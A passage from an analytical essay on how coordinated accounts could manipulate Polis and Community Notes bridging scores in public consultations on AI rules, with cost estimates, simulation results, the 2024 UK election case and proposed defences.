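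Submitting many statements that restate P could sharply lower P's own score. In the common example, the 120 honest participants who oppose P are spread over both groups. If the copies came to dominate the map and Polis put those 120 in a group of their own, P's score would fall from 0.762 to about 0.008, although 88% of participants still supported it. This is an extreme case, and it would take many copies because most people would answer them the same way. There is some indirect evidence that related statements affect the groups. Gelauff recommends recording which statements derive from which, and reports that in initial simulations, accounting for these links could change the groups considerably.

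### Vague wording

Wording affects whether people agree with a statement. In the Uber consultation, Small and colleagues found that taxi supporters tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A company that wanted to avoid a strict rule might therefore submit a softer version that everyone can accept and that requires little of the company.

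In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found that more ambiguous statements did not win broader support in two large public discussions, although one might expect them to. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. They measured ambiguity by asking whether raters agreed on what a rule permits in particular cases. For each case they calculated 4x(1 − x), where x is the average judgment that the rule permits it, and averaged the results over the cases. A rule scores 0 if everyone reads it the same way and 1 if opinion is evenly split on every case.

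This analysis used language models as raters and its validation was preliminary, but the result suggests that vagueness won't make an unpopular statement popular. In Polis, though, a lukewarm "agree" counts as much as an enthusiastic one, so an attacker loses nothing if voters are less enthusiastic. If a vague rule gets about as many votes as a precise one, a company can replace the precise rule with the vague one and keep its freedom to interpret the result. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and colleagues in which different systems applying the same written principles agreed only 73% of the time.

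A statement can also be bland without being ambiguous, and a measure of ambiguity won't detect this. Everyone may understand "The AI should be polite" in the same way, but a developer whose model is already polite would have nothing to change.

### Moderation

Moderators are the main defence against strategic statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* describes two settings. Under strict moderation, the default, participants see a statement only after a moderator accepts it. Under permissive moderation, they see it at once and a moderator may remove it later. Of the 115 conversations in Gelauff's study with a known setting, 59 used strict moderation.

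Permissive moderation lets a bad statement collect votes before moderators remove it. Across Gelauff's data, participants cast about 161,000 votes on statements that moderators later rejected, not counting the automatic agree vote from each statement's author. Polis drops rejected statements from its calculation of the groups, but participants have already wasted time voting on them. Because each update to the groups starts from the previous one, a batch of removed statements might also still have some effect on the groups.

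Strict moderation stops this but gives moderators more control over what participants see. Moderators rejected 48% of all participant statements in exhaustible conversations and 45% in open-ended ones. A few large conversations account for many of these rejections. The median rejection rate per conversation was 14% for exhaustible conversations and 30% for open-ended ones.

Moderators could use this power to remove opinions they dislike. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that already had at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversations. The rejected ones drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed on them, and disagreement was not significantly higher. This is what we would expect if moderators mainly removed unclear or irrelevant statements. But under strict moderation, a biased moderator would do the most harm by rejecting statements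 before anyone voted, and the comparison can't include those statements.

Ordinary moderation rules leave plenty of room for judgment. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* allows moderators to reject factual claims that can't easily be verified, which would cover many statements about what AI systems do. The Computational Democracy Project's guide treats "We need better traffic management" and "Traffic management has been really bad" as duplicates and advises moderators to reject whichever comes second. An attacker could exploit this by submitting first. If a bloc submits "The AI should remind users that it can make mistakes", a moderator might reject as a duplicate a later, more demanding statement that the AI should say when it is unsure of a particular answer.

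Organizers can shape the agenda without rejecting any statements. They wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened, and in the median conversation these made up 17.6% of the final list. They can have Polis show their statements first. These opening statements were also more divisive than the participants' own, with disagreements making up 29% of votes on them, against 17%. Early, divisive statements help to determine the map. Before the public has written anything, an organizer can therefore influence which opinion groups will appear. Organizers can also add background questions, such as whether someone uses a chatbot at work. These questions have a fixed priority of 49, almost ten times that of a new statement with no votes.

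Organizers added statements during voting in 61% of the conversations. Close to 10% of these additions were near-duplicates of an earlier participant statement, compared with 0.2% that resembled a later one. Many of the near-duplicates were probably corrections, because Polis doesn't let organizers edit a statement and the official guide tells them to split statements that contain two ideas. Rewording is often helpful, but it also lets an organizer replace a participant's demand with a milder one.

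Participants would have trouble noticing any of this, since Polis doesn't tell them whether a moderator accepted their statement. The guide recommends publishing the full data afterwards, including rejected statements, which lets outsiders check the moderators' choices. The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* claims that many attacks would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data" but withholds the details to avoid helping attackers. Ten accounts that all pass on the same new statement would stand out in the voting record, but the published files don't include moderators' reasons or the times of rejections.

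## Fabricated agreement in Community Notes

Most of what we know about manipulating Polis comes from reading its code. The evidence on bridging scores is much better, because X has made the Community Notes scoring software public and publishes the notes and ratings daily. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, counted 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes in the data from January 2025. People have also tried to manipulate the ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes Telegram channels that urged subscribers to rate particular notes as unhelpful.

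Unlike an AI consultation, Community Notes runs continuously, and its raters choose which notes to rate and build up a record over months or years. If later ratings of a note are unfavourable, X stops showing it. An AI consultation usually lasts days or weeks, its participants arrive with no record, and the developer may have trained a model on the result before anyone notices a problem. A suspicious result is also harder to recognize in an AI consultation, because a rule for an AI system expresses what people want, while a note makes a factual claim that outsiders can check.

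### How the score works

When Community Notes began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the bridging score that replaced it. The software predicts how each rater will rate each note:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

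A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The global mean, μ, measures how generous raters are overall, and the rater intercept, i_u, measures how much more or less generous this rater is. The rater factor, f_u, is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor, f_n, measures how strongly the note appeals to raters at one end of that scale. The product of the two factors raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

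The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after the software accounts for the raters' generosity and viewpoints. X shows a note publicly only if its intercept exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40.

Nobody tells the software what the viewpoints are. It finds them by choosing the values that best fit all the ratings, which in practice usually produces a scale from one political side to the other. Unlike Polis, it doesn't divide people into groups. To keep the values from becoming too large, it adds a penalty for their size and minimizes the total over all ratings:

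(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

In the 2022 weights, the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the software attributes ratings to viewpoints as far as it can before it gives a note a high intercept.

The score works well when people rate honestly. Wojcik and colleagues report that, in a survey of Twitter users, Republicans found the notes it selected about ten percentage points more helpful than those selected by simpler methods, and Democrats about three points more.

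### Why one side's support is not enough

Suppose 100 raters with a factor of 0.5 all rate a note as helpful. If μ and i_u are both 0.17, their average values in the data Selvam and colleagues used, they account for 0.34 of each rating. The remaining 0.66 must come from the note's intercept, its factor or both.

The model penalizes large factors less than large intercepts, so the best fit gives the note a factor of about 0.69. Multiplied by the raters' factor of 0.5, that accounts for about 0.34 of the rating. The intercept is only 0.275, so X doesn't show the note even though every rater liked it, and ten thousand more supporters from the same side wouldn't change that.

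Now suppose 50 of the raters have a factor of 0.5 and 50 have a factor of −0.5. A positive note factor would raise the predicted ratings for the first group and lower them for the second, so it can't explain why everyone liked the note. The intercept rises to 0.574 instead, and X shows the note.

| Raters at 0.5 | Raters at −0.5 | Note intercept | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 helpful | none | 0.275 | no |
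| 50 helpful | 50 helpful | 0.574 | yes |
| 100 helpful | 4 helpful | 0.406 | yes |
| 100 helpful | 20 not helpful | 0.176 | no |
| 100 helpful | 20 not helpful, 30 helpful | 0.401 | yes |

These figures are for a note with about the average number of ratings, with the raters' factors held fixed. The number of ratings matters because X's software scales the penalties by that average.

The third row shows how an attacker could exploit the score. If nobody on the other side has rated the note, four accounts that appear to belong to that side can get it shown. If twenty honest raters on that side oppose the note, the attacker needs thirty. The score is therefore easiest to manipulate when a note has plenty of support on one side and few ratings from the other.

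New accounts have some of this influence from the start. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain that the penalty pulls a new rater's factor towards zero, so the software treats newcomers as neutral until they have rated enough notes. This keeps a few early ratings from placing someone at an extreme, but it also makes a partisan newcomer look impartial. In the example with 100 supporters on one side, 15 neutral accounts would push the note over the threshold. Under the 2022 rules, each of those accounts would first have needed at least ten ratings to be counted.

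### P and Q under a bridging score

The same model can score the statements in the common example. Suppose the 600 honest participants have a factor of −0.5 and the 400 have a factor of 0.5. Suppose also that agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing counts as 0, and the threshold is again 0.40. The popular statement P has an intercept of 0.46, and the unpopular statement Q has an intercept of −0.25.

If the bloc's fifty accounts join the smaller group and disagree with P, P's intercept falls only to 0.42. Blocking P takes about 87 accounts, compared with 22 under Polis's formula and the 2023 cutoff. The gap depends partly on where the two thresholds are set, but averaging across viewpoints also gives a small group less power to block a statement than multiplying the groups' scores does.

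To install Q, the bloc's position matters much more than its size:

| Rule | Accounts needed to install Q |
|---|---|
| Plain count with an 80% threshold | 3,750 |
| Bridging score, bloc spread over both sides | about 3,750 |
| Bridging score, whole bloc in the smaller group | no number is enough |

When raters are balanced across the two sides, an intercept of 0.40 corresponds to 80% agreement, so a bloc that can appear on both sides faces only an ordinary 80% rule. If its accounts had to stay on one side, it could never install Q, however many accounts it had. The bridging score therefore adds protection against installing Q only if the bloc cannot fake a range of viewpoints.

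Fifty accounts, even with a spread of viewpoints, are far too few to install Q when 1,000 honest people vote on it. If each statement gets only 139 honest votes, as in the 2023 exercise, installing Q takes about 520 accounts and blocking P takes about 12.

### Building a false record

Selvam and colleagues tested whether accounts controlled by one attacker could acquire different viewpoints. They disclose that four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI and that the lead author, who is at Stanford, was an intern on the team. xAI has an interest in presenting the system as secure, which makes the weaknesses they report more credible and their reassurances less so. Because X publishes the code and data, outsiders can check the calculations.

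Researchers have studied an attack in which each account first rates ordinary notes as a person with a particular viewpoint would. Once the accounts have different rating records, they all support the same target note, and the software counts their support as agreement between people who usually disagree.

To give an account a chosen viewpoint, an attacker must know roughly how people with that viewpoint would rate each note. X publishes ratings only after 48 hours, so the researchers trained a model to predict a note's factor and intercept from its text alone. They then simulated 100 accounts with target factors spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Each account rated 100 randomly chosen notes, giving the rating closest to what the scoring formula predicted for its target viewpoint. When the researchers reran the scoring software with these ratings included, the accounts' factors spanned −0.4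 to 0.4.

The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to push real notes over the threshold. They used notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. At each step, they added whichever rating raised the intercept most, until the note passed 0.40.

| Notes with an intercept below | Share movable with fewer than 10 ratings, accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Same, accounts between −1 and 1 |
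|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main figure is that up to 10.7% of notes below the median could pass the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, assuming the attacker can use the full range of viewpoints found among real raters. The figure is 7.0% within the range that the simulated accounts reached.

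The attack works mainly on notes that already have fair support. Raters had broadly rejected the notes with intercepts below −0.05, and none of these could pass with so few ratings. This fits the result for Q, whose intercept was −0.25. In an AI consultation, a bridging score would probably protect the public less well from a weak or self-serving rule that many people find acceptable than from one that most people dislike.

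Exact control over the accounts' viewpoints made little difference. When the researchers placed each account at random within 0.15 of its ideal position, 99% of cases needed at most one extra rating.

### How a "not helpful" rating can raise the score

The researchers also found that rating a note "not helpful" can increase its intercept. This can happen because, if the raters' own values are fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to points on a graph. Each point represents one rater, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and their rating, minus the part explained by generosity, on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's factor, and its height where the rater's factor is zero is the note's intercept.

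Suppose 100 raters at −0.5 all rate a note "helpful". As in the first example, the intercept is 0.275. A rater at −1 then rates the note "not helpful", which pulls down the left end of the line. Because the 100 ratings hold the line in place at −0.5, it tilts and rises at zero, so the intercept increases to 0.312. A "helpful" rating from the same rater would have raised it to only 0.283.

Selvam and colleagues give the exact condition. When N raters have an average factor of x̄ and a variance of s², a "not helpful" rating from someone at x does more for the intercept than a "helpful" one if

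s² < x̄ × (x − x̄) − 0.03 × (1 + 1/N)

The 0.03 is the 2022 penalty on factors. The right-hand side is positive only if the new rater is on the same side of zero as the existing raters and further from it, and the existing raters are close together.

This effect has some logic. If someone on the far left dislikes a note that the moderate left likes, the note may appeal to people further right. But the software has no ratings from the right, so it is only extrapolating. An AI consultation that used the same model could raise a rule's score because somebody voted against it, which would be hard to justify to participants.

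### What an attack would cost

Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attacker could manipulate one note's score for $30.50. The attacker would need ten accounts, each with a phone number on a cheap prepaid plan ($3 a month), and would cast one rating from each (five cents for ten seconds of work). Predicting how notes will score would add almost nothing to the cost.

The estimate omits some costs. It includes only one month of phone service, although accounts must be at least six months old, and only the ratings on the target note. Having each account first rate 100 notes, as in the simulation, would add $50. If the attacker also had to keep the phone numbers for six months, the total would be about $230. That is still very little for a company or political campaign, which could also reuse the accounts on other notes.

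Accounts could be cheaper on Meta's *Community Notes*. It also requires an account more than six months old, but contributors can set up two-factor authentication instead of verifying a phone number, and phone numbers make up almost all of the $30.50.

### X's other safeguards

The strongest objection to the study is that it tested attacks on only the core model, without the safeguards that X runs on top of it. The percentages therefore don't measure how many notes an attacker could get shown on X. The paper describes several safeguards but gives no figures for how many simulated attacks they would stop.

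Correlated-rater detection looks for accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often. X can drop those ratings, or recalculate the scores without them and see which notes change a lot. Social Media Today quotes X's announcement that it had extended this detection to coordination between note writers and raters. Ratings from such coordination no longer help a note reach helpful status.

This safeguard is the closest match to the attack, but it relies on repetition. Accounts with fabricated viewpoints disagree with each other on most notes and agree only on their targets, so they become easier to detect each time the attacker uses them together. In a one-off AI consultation, a bloc might have only one or two targets, which would leave the organizers with very little evidence of coordination.

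X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more. This prevents the "not helpful" effect in the example above, where everyone was on the same side. The requirement does little against accounts spread over both sides, because they supply the required ratings themselves. The four accounts in the earlier table would meet the minimum exactly.

Another safeguard recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. If a note then scores too low, it must collect more ratings. This limits how often an attacker can reuse the same accounts, but accounts that have each rated about a hundred notes are unlikely to be in that 0.1%. In a consultation with 1,050 participants, the rule would exclude one person.

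The 2022 version also filtered out raters whose early ratings matched a note's eventual status less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this removed about half of the raters. But it probably wouldn't remove many fabricated accounts, because their ratings are based on predictions of how notes will score and should usually match the majority on notes with a clear outcome.

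On X, honest raters can also undo an attack. More people see and rate a note once it goes public, so a poor note may lose its status. X holds some notes back to collect more ratings before showing them. Once voting closes in an AI consultation, no later ratings can correct the result unless the organizers put the selected statements to a second vote.

Some of the study's assumptions make the attack look harder than it is. Adding the best rating at each step may miss a combination that needs fewer ratings. The simulated accounts also had average generosity, but the software treats approval from an account that usually rates notes harshly as stronger evidence that a note is good.

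### Asking a random sample

Selvam and colleagues also developed a new defence, which X has deployed. The attack works mostly because people can choose which notes they rate. An honest rater sees a tiny fraction of all notes, while a bloc can have all its accounts rate the same note.

If the system instead asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts to expect ten of them in the sample. At $3 an account, the cost would rise from about $30 to about $3,000. Recruitment protected the 2023 Polis exercise in the same way.

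Relying only on such a sample would throw away most ratings and delay the notes. X therefore lets everyone rate any note, but it also calculates a second score from ratings it has solicited through notifications or a feed of notes that need attention. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note.

The deployed version is probably weaker than the calculation suggests. The hundredfold figure is an illustration for a 1% random sample, and the paper doesn't report what share of contributors X asks or how many bad notes the check has stopped. Contributors also choose whether to respond. If a bloc controls 1% of the accounts and always answers, while honest contributors answer one request in ten, the bloc supplies about 9% of the solicited ratings. The check can only keep notes from being shown, so it can't help a good note that a bloc has voted down.

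Random assignment would also help in an AI consultation where each participant votes on only part of the list. Suppose each of the 1,000 honest participants votes on about 14% of the statements, so that a statement gets 139 honest votes. If the fifty bloc accounts can all vote on the same statement, they cast 26% of its votes. If the software assigns statements at random and participants can't ask for more, about seven of the fifty will be given that statement, and their share falls to just under 5%.

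Seven accounts couldn't block P under the bridging score, where blocking takes about 12 accounts. They could still block it under Polis's formula with the 2023 cutoff, where two or three are enough. Random assignment stops a bloc from concentrating its votes, but the bloc keeps the influence that comes from its share of the participants. Random assignment therefore works best when the organizers also control who takes part.

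### Choosing an apparent viewpoint

The basic weakness affects any rule that infers people's viewpoints from their past votes, not just X's formula, because people can choose which viewpoint they appear to have by how they vote. Meta illustrates the inference with three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football as helpful and Maria rates all five as unhelpful, so Maria probably has a different view. But one person with two accounts could vote like Harshita on the first and like Maria on the second. If both accounts later supported the same note, the system would count this as agreement between opponents.

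Polis has the same weakness, since a bloc can enter an opinion group by voting as its members do. Faking a viewpoint may even be easier in a consultation than on X, because the accounts don't need a long history, only a few dozen votes in the same session as the vote on the target. But the attacker has no large archive of earlier ratings to learn how each side votes, unless the organizers have published data from a similar exercise or show results during voting.

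Organizers can define the groups in advance instead of inferring viewpoints. According to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), the consultation platform Remesh typically does this, for example with Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project, and scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Voting then can't change which group an account belongs to, but participants may lie about their group when they join, so the organizers have to verify it. Verification is feasible for nationality but much harder for opinions about AI. An attacker who gets accounts into the smallest group can easily block statements, because the lowest approval rate decides the score.

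Blair and colleagues propose another score, pairwise disagreement, which still relies on past votes but makes fabricated diversity less useful. For every pair of people who approve a statement, it measures how often the two disagree about other statements, then adds up the results. A statement scores well if it has many supporters who otherwise disagree. The researchers designed the score because a single division into groups can miss important differences, but it also affects what a small bloc can do.

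In the common example, Q has 100 supporters once the bloc has joined, which makes 4,950 pairs. P has 880 supporters and 386,760 pairs. Even if every pair of Q's supporters disagreed about everything else, Q could overtake P only if P's supporters disagreed with one another on less than 1.3% of statements on average. Votes against a statement don't subtract from its score, so fifty accounts can hurt P only by helping its rivals.

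This score protects minorities less than Polis's does. Suppose all 600 members of the larger group approve a statement and all 400 members of the smaller one reject it. Polis would score it close to zero, but its pairwise-disagreement score could still be fairly high, because the 600 disagree among themselves about other things.

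## Suppression of notes by organized raters

To get a note shown under a bridging score, an attacker has to fake agreement between opponents. Blocking a note is simpler because the note needs support from both sides. Accounts on just one side can keep it hidden by rating it "not helpful", without building false records first.

The number of accounts needed to suppress a note depends on who rated it helpful. The table below applies the scoring model from the previous section to notes that 100 people have rated helpful. Raters on side A have a factor of 0.5, those on side B have a factor of −0.5, and the threshold is 0.40.

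| Helpful ratings (side A / side B) | Note intercept | "Not helpful" ratings needed, all from side A | Same, all from side B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.574 | 32 | 32 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.553 | 33 | 17 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.489 | 19 | 6 |

A note is easiest to block from the side that has given it the fewest ratings. In the last row, six accounts on side B hide a note that 100 of its 106 raters found helpful.

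Opponents can also block a note by not rating it, since one side's support is never enough, but this takes far more people than voting no. In the common example, the popular statement P has an intercept of 0.46. It drops below 0.40 if 61 of its 340 supporters in the smaller group vote against it instead, or if 187 of them don't vote. An attacker who adds new accounts to vote against it needs 87, because each account adds an opponent without removing a supporter.

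### A simulated attack

It is hard to measure how much damage dishonest raters do on X because nobody knows the true quality of the notes or the raters' motives. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, therefore ran X's public scoring software on simulated data. They generated 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, and matched the number of ratings per note and per rater to the pattern on X.

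Each simulated note has a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater has a true generosity and viewpoint. Honest raters combine these values using the same formula as X's software. They usually choose "helpful" if the result is well above one half and "not helpful" if it is well below. A note deserves to be shown if its true helpfulness exceeds 0.4 and its viewpoint isn't too extreme.

Bad raters rate notes honestly when the notes' true helpfulness is below 0.4. Above that, they swap the probabilities of the two ratings, so the more helpful a note is, the more likely they are to reject it. Some bad raters do this to every helpful note, while coordinated ones do it only to helpful notes on one side of the viewpoint scale.

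The software failed to publish many deserving notes even without an attack. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3% of the notes that should have been published. When a realistic share of the ratings was missing, it missed 30–40% under favourable conditions and more than 80% when some raters were much more generous than others. The missing ratings may not explain the whole difference, because the spread of note quality also differed between the two tests. Still, an AI consultation in which everyone votes on a short list should make fewer such errors than one in which each person sees a small part of a long list.

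Once coordinated bad raters made up about 5% of all raters, the software began to miss a larger share of the targeted notes than of the others. When they reached about 20%, it missed every targeted note that should have been shown, while notes on the other side were unaffected. The software went from publishing about 20% of targeted notes to about 1%, and nearly all of the few it still published were unhelpful.

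Truong and colleagues found that attackers had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes, which they summarize as 5–20%. The share depended on how polarized the honest raters were and whether they preferred notes from one side. The upper end is consistent with the 80% agreement that a note needs when raters are balanced, since a fifth of them can then block a note that everybody else likes. The bloc of fifty in the common example makes up 4.8% of participants, just below the lowest figure.

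Bad raters who attacked all helpful notes did even more damage without coordinating. When they made up about 12% of raters and always behaved badly, the software published no helpful notes.

X filters out raters who often disagree with the notes' eventual status, which should catch bad raters. The filter removed most of the indiscriminate ones while they were rare, but once they made up around 12% of raters, they had changed the outcomes that the filter used to judge everyone. When attackers coordinated, most of the raters it removed were honest, and switching it off made little difference to the results.

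### What the simulation leaves out

Some of the simulation's assumptions favor X. Its raters follow the formula that the software assumes, which places viewpoints on a single scale, whereas real people disagree in more complicated ways. The bad raters also can't choose which notes to rate, so if they make up 5% of raters, they cast about 5% of the ratings on a typical note.

On X, a group can concentrate its ratings on one note. The data that Truong and colleagues used to calibrate the simulation contain 133 million ratings of 1.87 million notes, or about 71 per note. Eighteen accounts acting together could therefore cast a fifth of the ratings on an average note, although they would be a negligible share of X's roughly one million raters.

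The simulation favours the attackers in other ways. Bad raters know exactly which notes deserve to be shown and which side each note is on. All the ratings are scored together, so honest raters can't respond to an attack, and publication depends only on the core model and the rater filter, without X's other safeguards. The simulation is therefore good evidence that organized raters can suppress one side's notes under the core model, but we can't tell from its percentages how many accounts this would take on X.

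Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden drop in the number of notes published on one side. That requires knowing which side each note is on. The software's estimates of this can be inaccurate, so somebody would have to classify the notes independently.

### The 2024 UK election

The news outlet Indicator found what it says may be the first documented case of people systematically manipulating Community Notes for political purposes. During the 2024 UK general election, five accounts worked to remove corrective notes from posts by Conservative politicians. Two of them were active almost only during the election.

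The accounts concentrated on 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others tied to the party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on these posts as unhelpful. They also wrote their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes with identical wording. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and neither X nor the Conservative and Labour press offices answered its questions before publication.

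There is good evidence that the accounts coordinated, because people acting independently rarely post the same text on the same side of the same disputes. Their effect is much less clear. Indicator reports that an unusually high proportion of the notes on these posts lost their helpful status, but says only that the campaign "appears" to have caused this. It also reports that the accounts failed to remove some notes and were sometimes right about the notes they opposed.

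Notes on a prime minister's posts during an election might disappear unusually often anyway, because many Conservative supporters would see them and could vote them down without having heard of the five accounts. The group may also have picked notes that were already close to losing their status. Comparing these notes with the average note on X can't rule out either explanation.

The scoring model gives some idea of what five accounts can do alone. Suppose 100 people, split evenly between the two sides, have rated a note and 90% of them found it helpful. Five "not helpful" ratings from one side would lower the note's intercept from 0.487 to about 0.451, so X would still show it. The five ratings would hide the note only if its intercept had started within about 0.03 of the threshold. The accounts could have hidden some marginal notes by themselves, but they would have needed help to hide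 most well-supported ones.

A better test would be to rerun X's scoring software without the five accounts' ratings and count how many of the lost notes would have stayed up. Researchers have done this for other groups of raters. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) examined about 184 million ratings and found that a fifth of raters cast roughly 80% of them. The most active raters were more politically polarized than the rest and kept returning to notes about the same people. When the researchers changed which raters the software counted, they found that a note's visibility often depended on a few dozen very active users.

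This makes it more plausible that a small group could have had a real effect in the UK. But it also means a few enthusiasts can, without planning to, determine whether a note is shown, which makes an organized campaign harder to identify from its results.

### Notes that disappear after display

X keeps updating a note's score for two weeks, so people who want to suppress notes can wait until one appears and then vote it down, instead of guessing which ones X will publish.

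Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, tracked 437,396 notes from late 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. Notes were more likely to disappear from posts about politics or health and from accounts with many followers. This supports the suspicion that Sunak's notes would have been likely to disappear anyway. However, notes on posts by right-leaning users were less likely to disappear than notes on posts by left-leaning users, although the study inferred users' political leaning from which American public figures they followed.

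Notes attract more ratings once they are displayed. Chuai and colleagues compared the four hours before a note appeared with the four hours after, and found that the number of ratings immediately rose by 39%. The increase was 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that stayed up.

Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for notes that later disappeared. To find the source of the opposition, the researchers compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's author. Once the note was visible, raters whose past ratings resembled the author's became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed with the author became more negative. This second group cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the eight-hour window.

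A bridging score can give such a small group a lot of influence because approval from the other side is often scarce. When the researchers reran the scoring software without the opponents' ratings, helpfulness scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

The researchers conclude that notes disappear more because of polarized or strategic rating than because they are poor. Their best evidence is that opponents also rated down notes that cited high-quality sources. The rerun is weaker evidence than it seems, since removing a note's opponents will make it look better under almost any rule. It shows that the opponents' ratings mattered, but not that they were insincere. A majority of favourable ratings doesn't prove that a note is good either, because bridging scores are designed to stop one enthusiastic side from deciding the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't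 separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

An AI consultation could avoid this problem by hiding the results until voting ends. If participants can see which statements are ahead, a bloc can save its votes for those most likely to be adopted.

### Giving consistent raters more weight

X's core model gives all raters the same influence over a note's intercept once it has accounted for their generosity and viewpoints. Goyal and colleagues propose to change this with quality-sensitive matrix factorization, which learns from past ratings how much weight each person deserves. It adds one number per rater, ρ_u, to the formula:

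predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

Here i_n is still the note's intercept, which represents its helpfulness, and the weight ρ_u measures how strongly this rater's ratings depend on it. Every rater's weight starts at 1, which gives the ordinary model. If a rater tends to approve notes that turn out to have high intercepts and reject those with low ones, beyond what viewpoint explains, their weight stays near 1 or rises above it. If their ratings are unrelated to the intercepts, their weight falls towards zero.

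The software calculates the weight by first subtracting the part of each rating that generosity and viewpoint explain. Call the remainder d. Then

ρ_u = (Σ d × i_n + λ) / (Σ i_n² + λ), or zero if this is negative

where the sums run over all the notes the person has rated, and λ pulls the result towards 1 when there are few of them. The software repeats the process several times, because the weights change the notes' intercepts and the intercepts change the weights.

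Goyal and colleagues found that simply giving more weight to people whose ratings are predictable favours extremists, since someone who always votes with their own side is very predictable. Their method instead gives extra weight only for consistency that a person's viewpoint can't explain.

The researchers tested the new model on 45 million ratings that 412,000 people gave to about 365,000 notes in the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the old model to reach the same accuracy, which could help X publish notes sooner. However, the researchers judged each model against its own later estimates, so a model that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also have done well. In a test on synthetic data, where they knew the right answers, the new model was more accurate than the old one,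 and its advantage grew with the share of bad raters.

The researchers then tested the method against coordinated suppression. They formed 100 groups of like-minded raters from the real data, using only raters who had cast at least 50 ratings. Each group gave the lowest rating to as many well-regarded notes from the other side as it had members. The researchers measured the damage as the average squared change in the notes' standardized scores. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, so the last column gives the reduction in the typical change.

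| Members per group | Squared change, ordinary model | Squared change, with weights | Reduction | Reduction in the typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% | 22% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% | 17% |

The method reduces the damage but leaves most of it. Goyal and colleagues don't report how many of the notes would have fallen below the display threshold, which is what an attacker cares about.

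### Patient attackers and honest dissenters

The method helped least against the smallest groups, probably because each member attacked only ten notes. An account's weight depends on its whole record, so a few dishonest ratings barely change it. Suppose an account accurately rates 100 ordinary notes whose intercepts are about 0.3 above or below zero. It then attacks one good note by rating it as though its intercept were −0.5 instead of 0.5. With the settings Goyal and colleagues used, the account's weight falls only from 1 to about 0.96.

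A patient attacker can therefore build a good reputation and then use it against a few targets, as the researchers acknowledge. The attacker might even gain more influence than an ordinary honest rater, since the top 1% of raters in their data had at least 1.45 times the usual weight. An account that followed software predictions like those of Selvam and colleagues could look like an unusually good judge. A large enough group could also shift the intercepts, which would change the standard by which the software evaluates every rater.

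The method works much better against raters who are careless or dishonest all the time. When the researchers replaced the ratings of 1,000 to 100,000 active raters with party-line votes, random votes or constant approval, these raters' average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while the honest raters' weight stayed at 1 or slightly above.

Honest raters who often disagree with the majority could lose influence too. Goyal and colleagues reply that the model attributes political disagreement to viewpoint and so doesn't reduce a rater's weight for it. In their data, weight had almost no relation to how extreme a rater's politics were. They add that an expert who spots a flaw others have missed will regain influence once later raters agree.

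This reply is reasonable for notes, which make factual claims that people can check, but much less so for rules about AI. Suppose members of the patients' association from the first section vote like everyone else on most statements, but reject several popular ones about medical advice because of their own experience. If their objections don't follow the main division between participants, a model with a single scale of viewpoints will count them as poor judgment. It will then reduce the patients' weight on every statement, including those they know most about. Later evidence can't prove the patients right, because they are expressing what they want, not predicting a fact. Goyal and colleagues defend unequal weights as a way to combine information, which they distinguish from voting.

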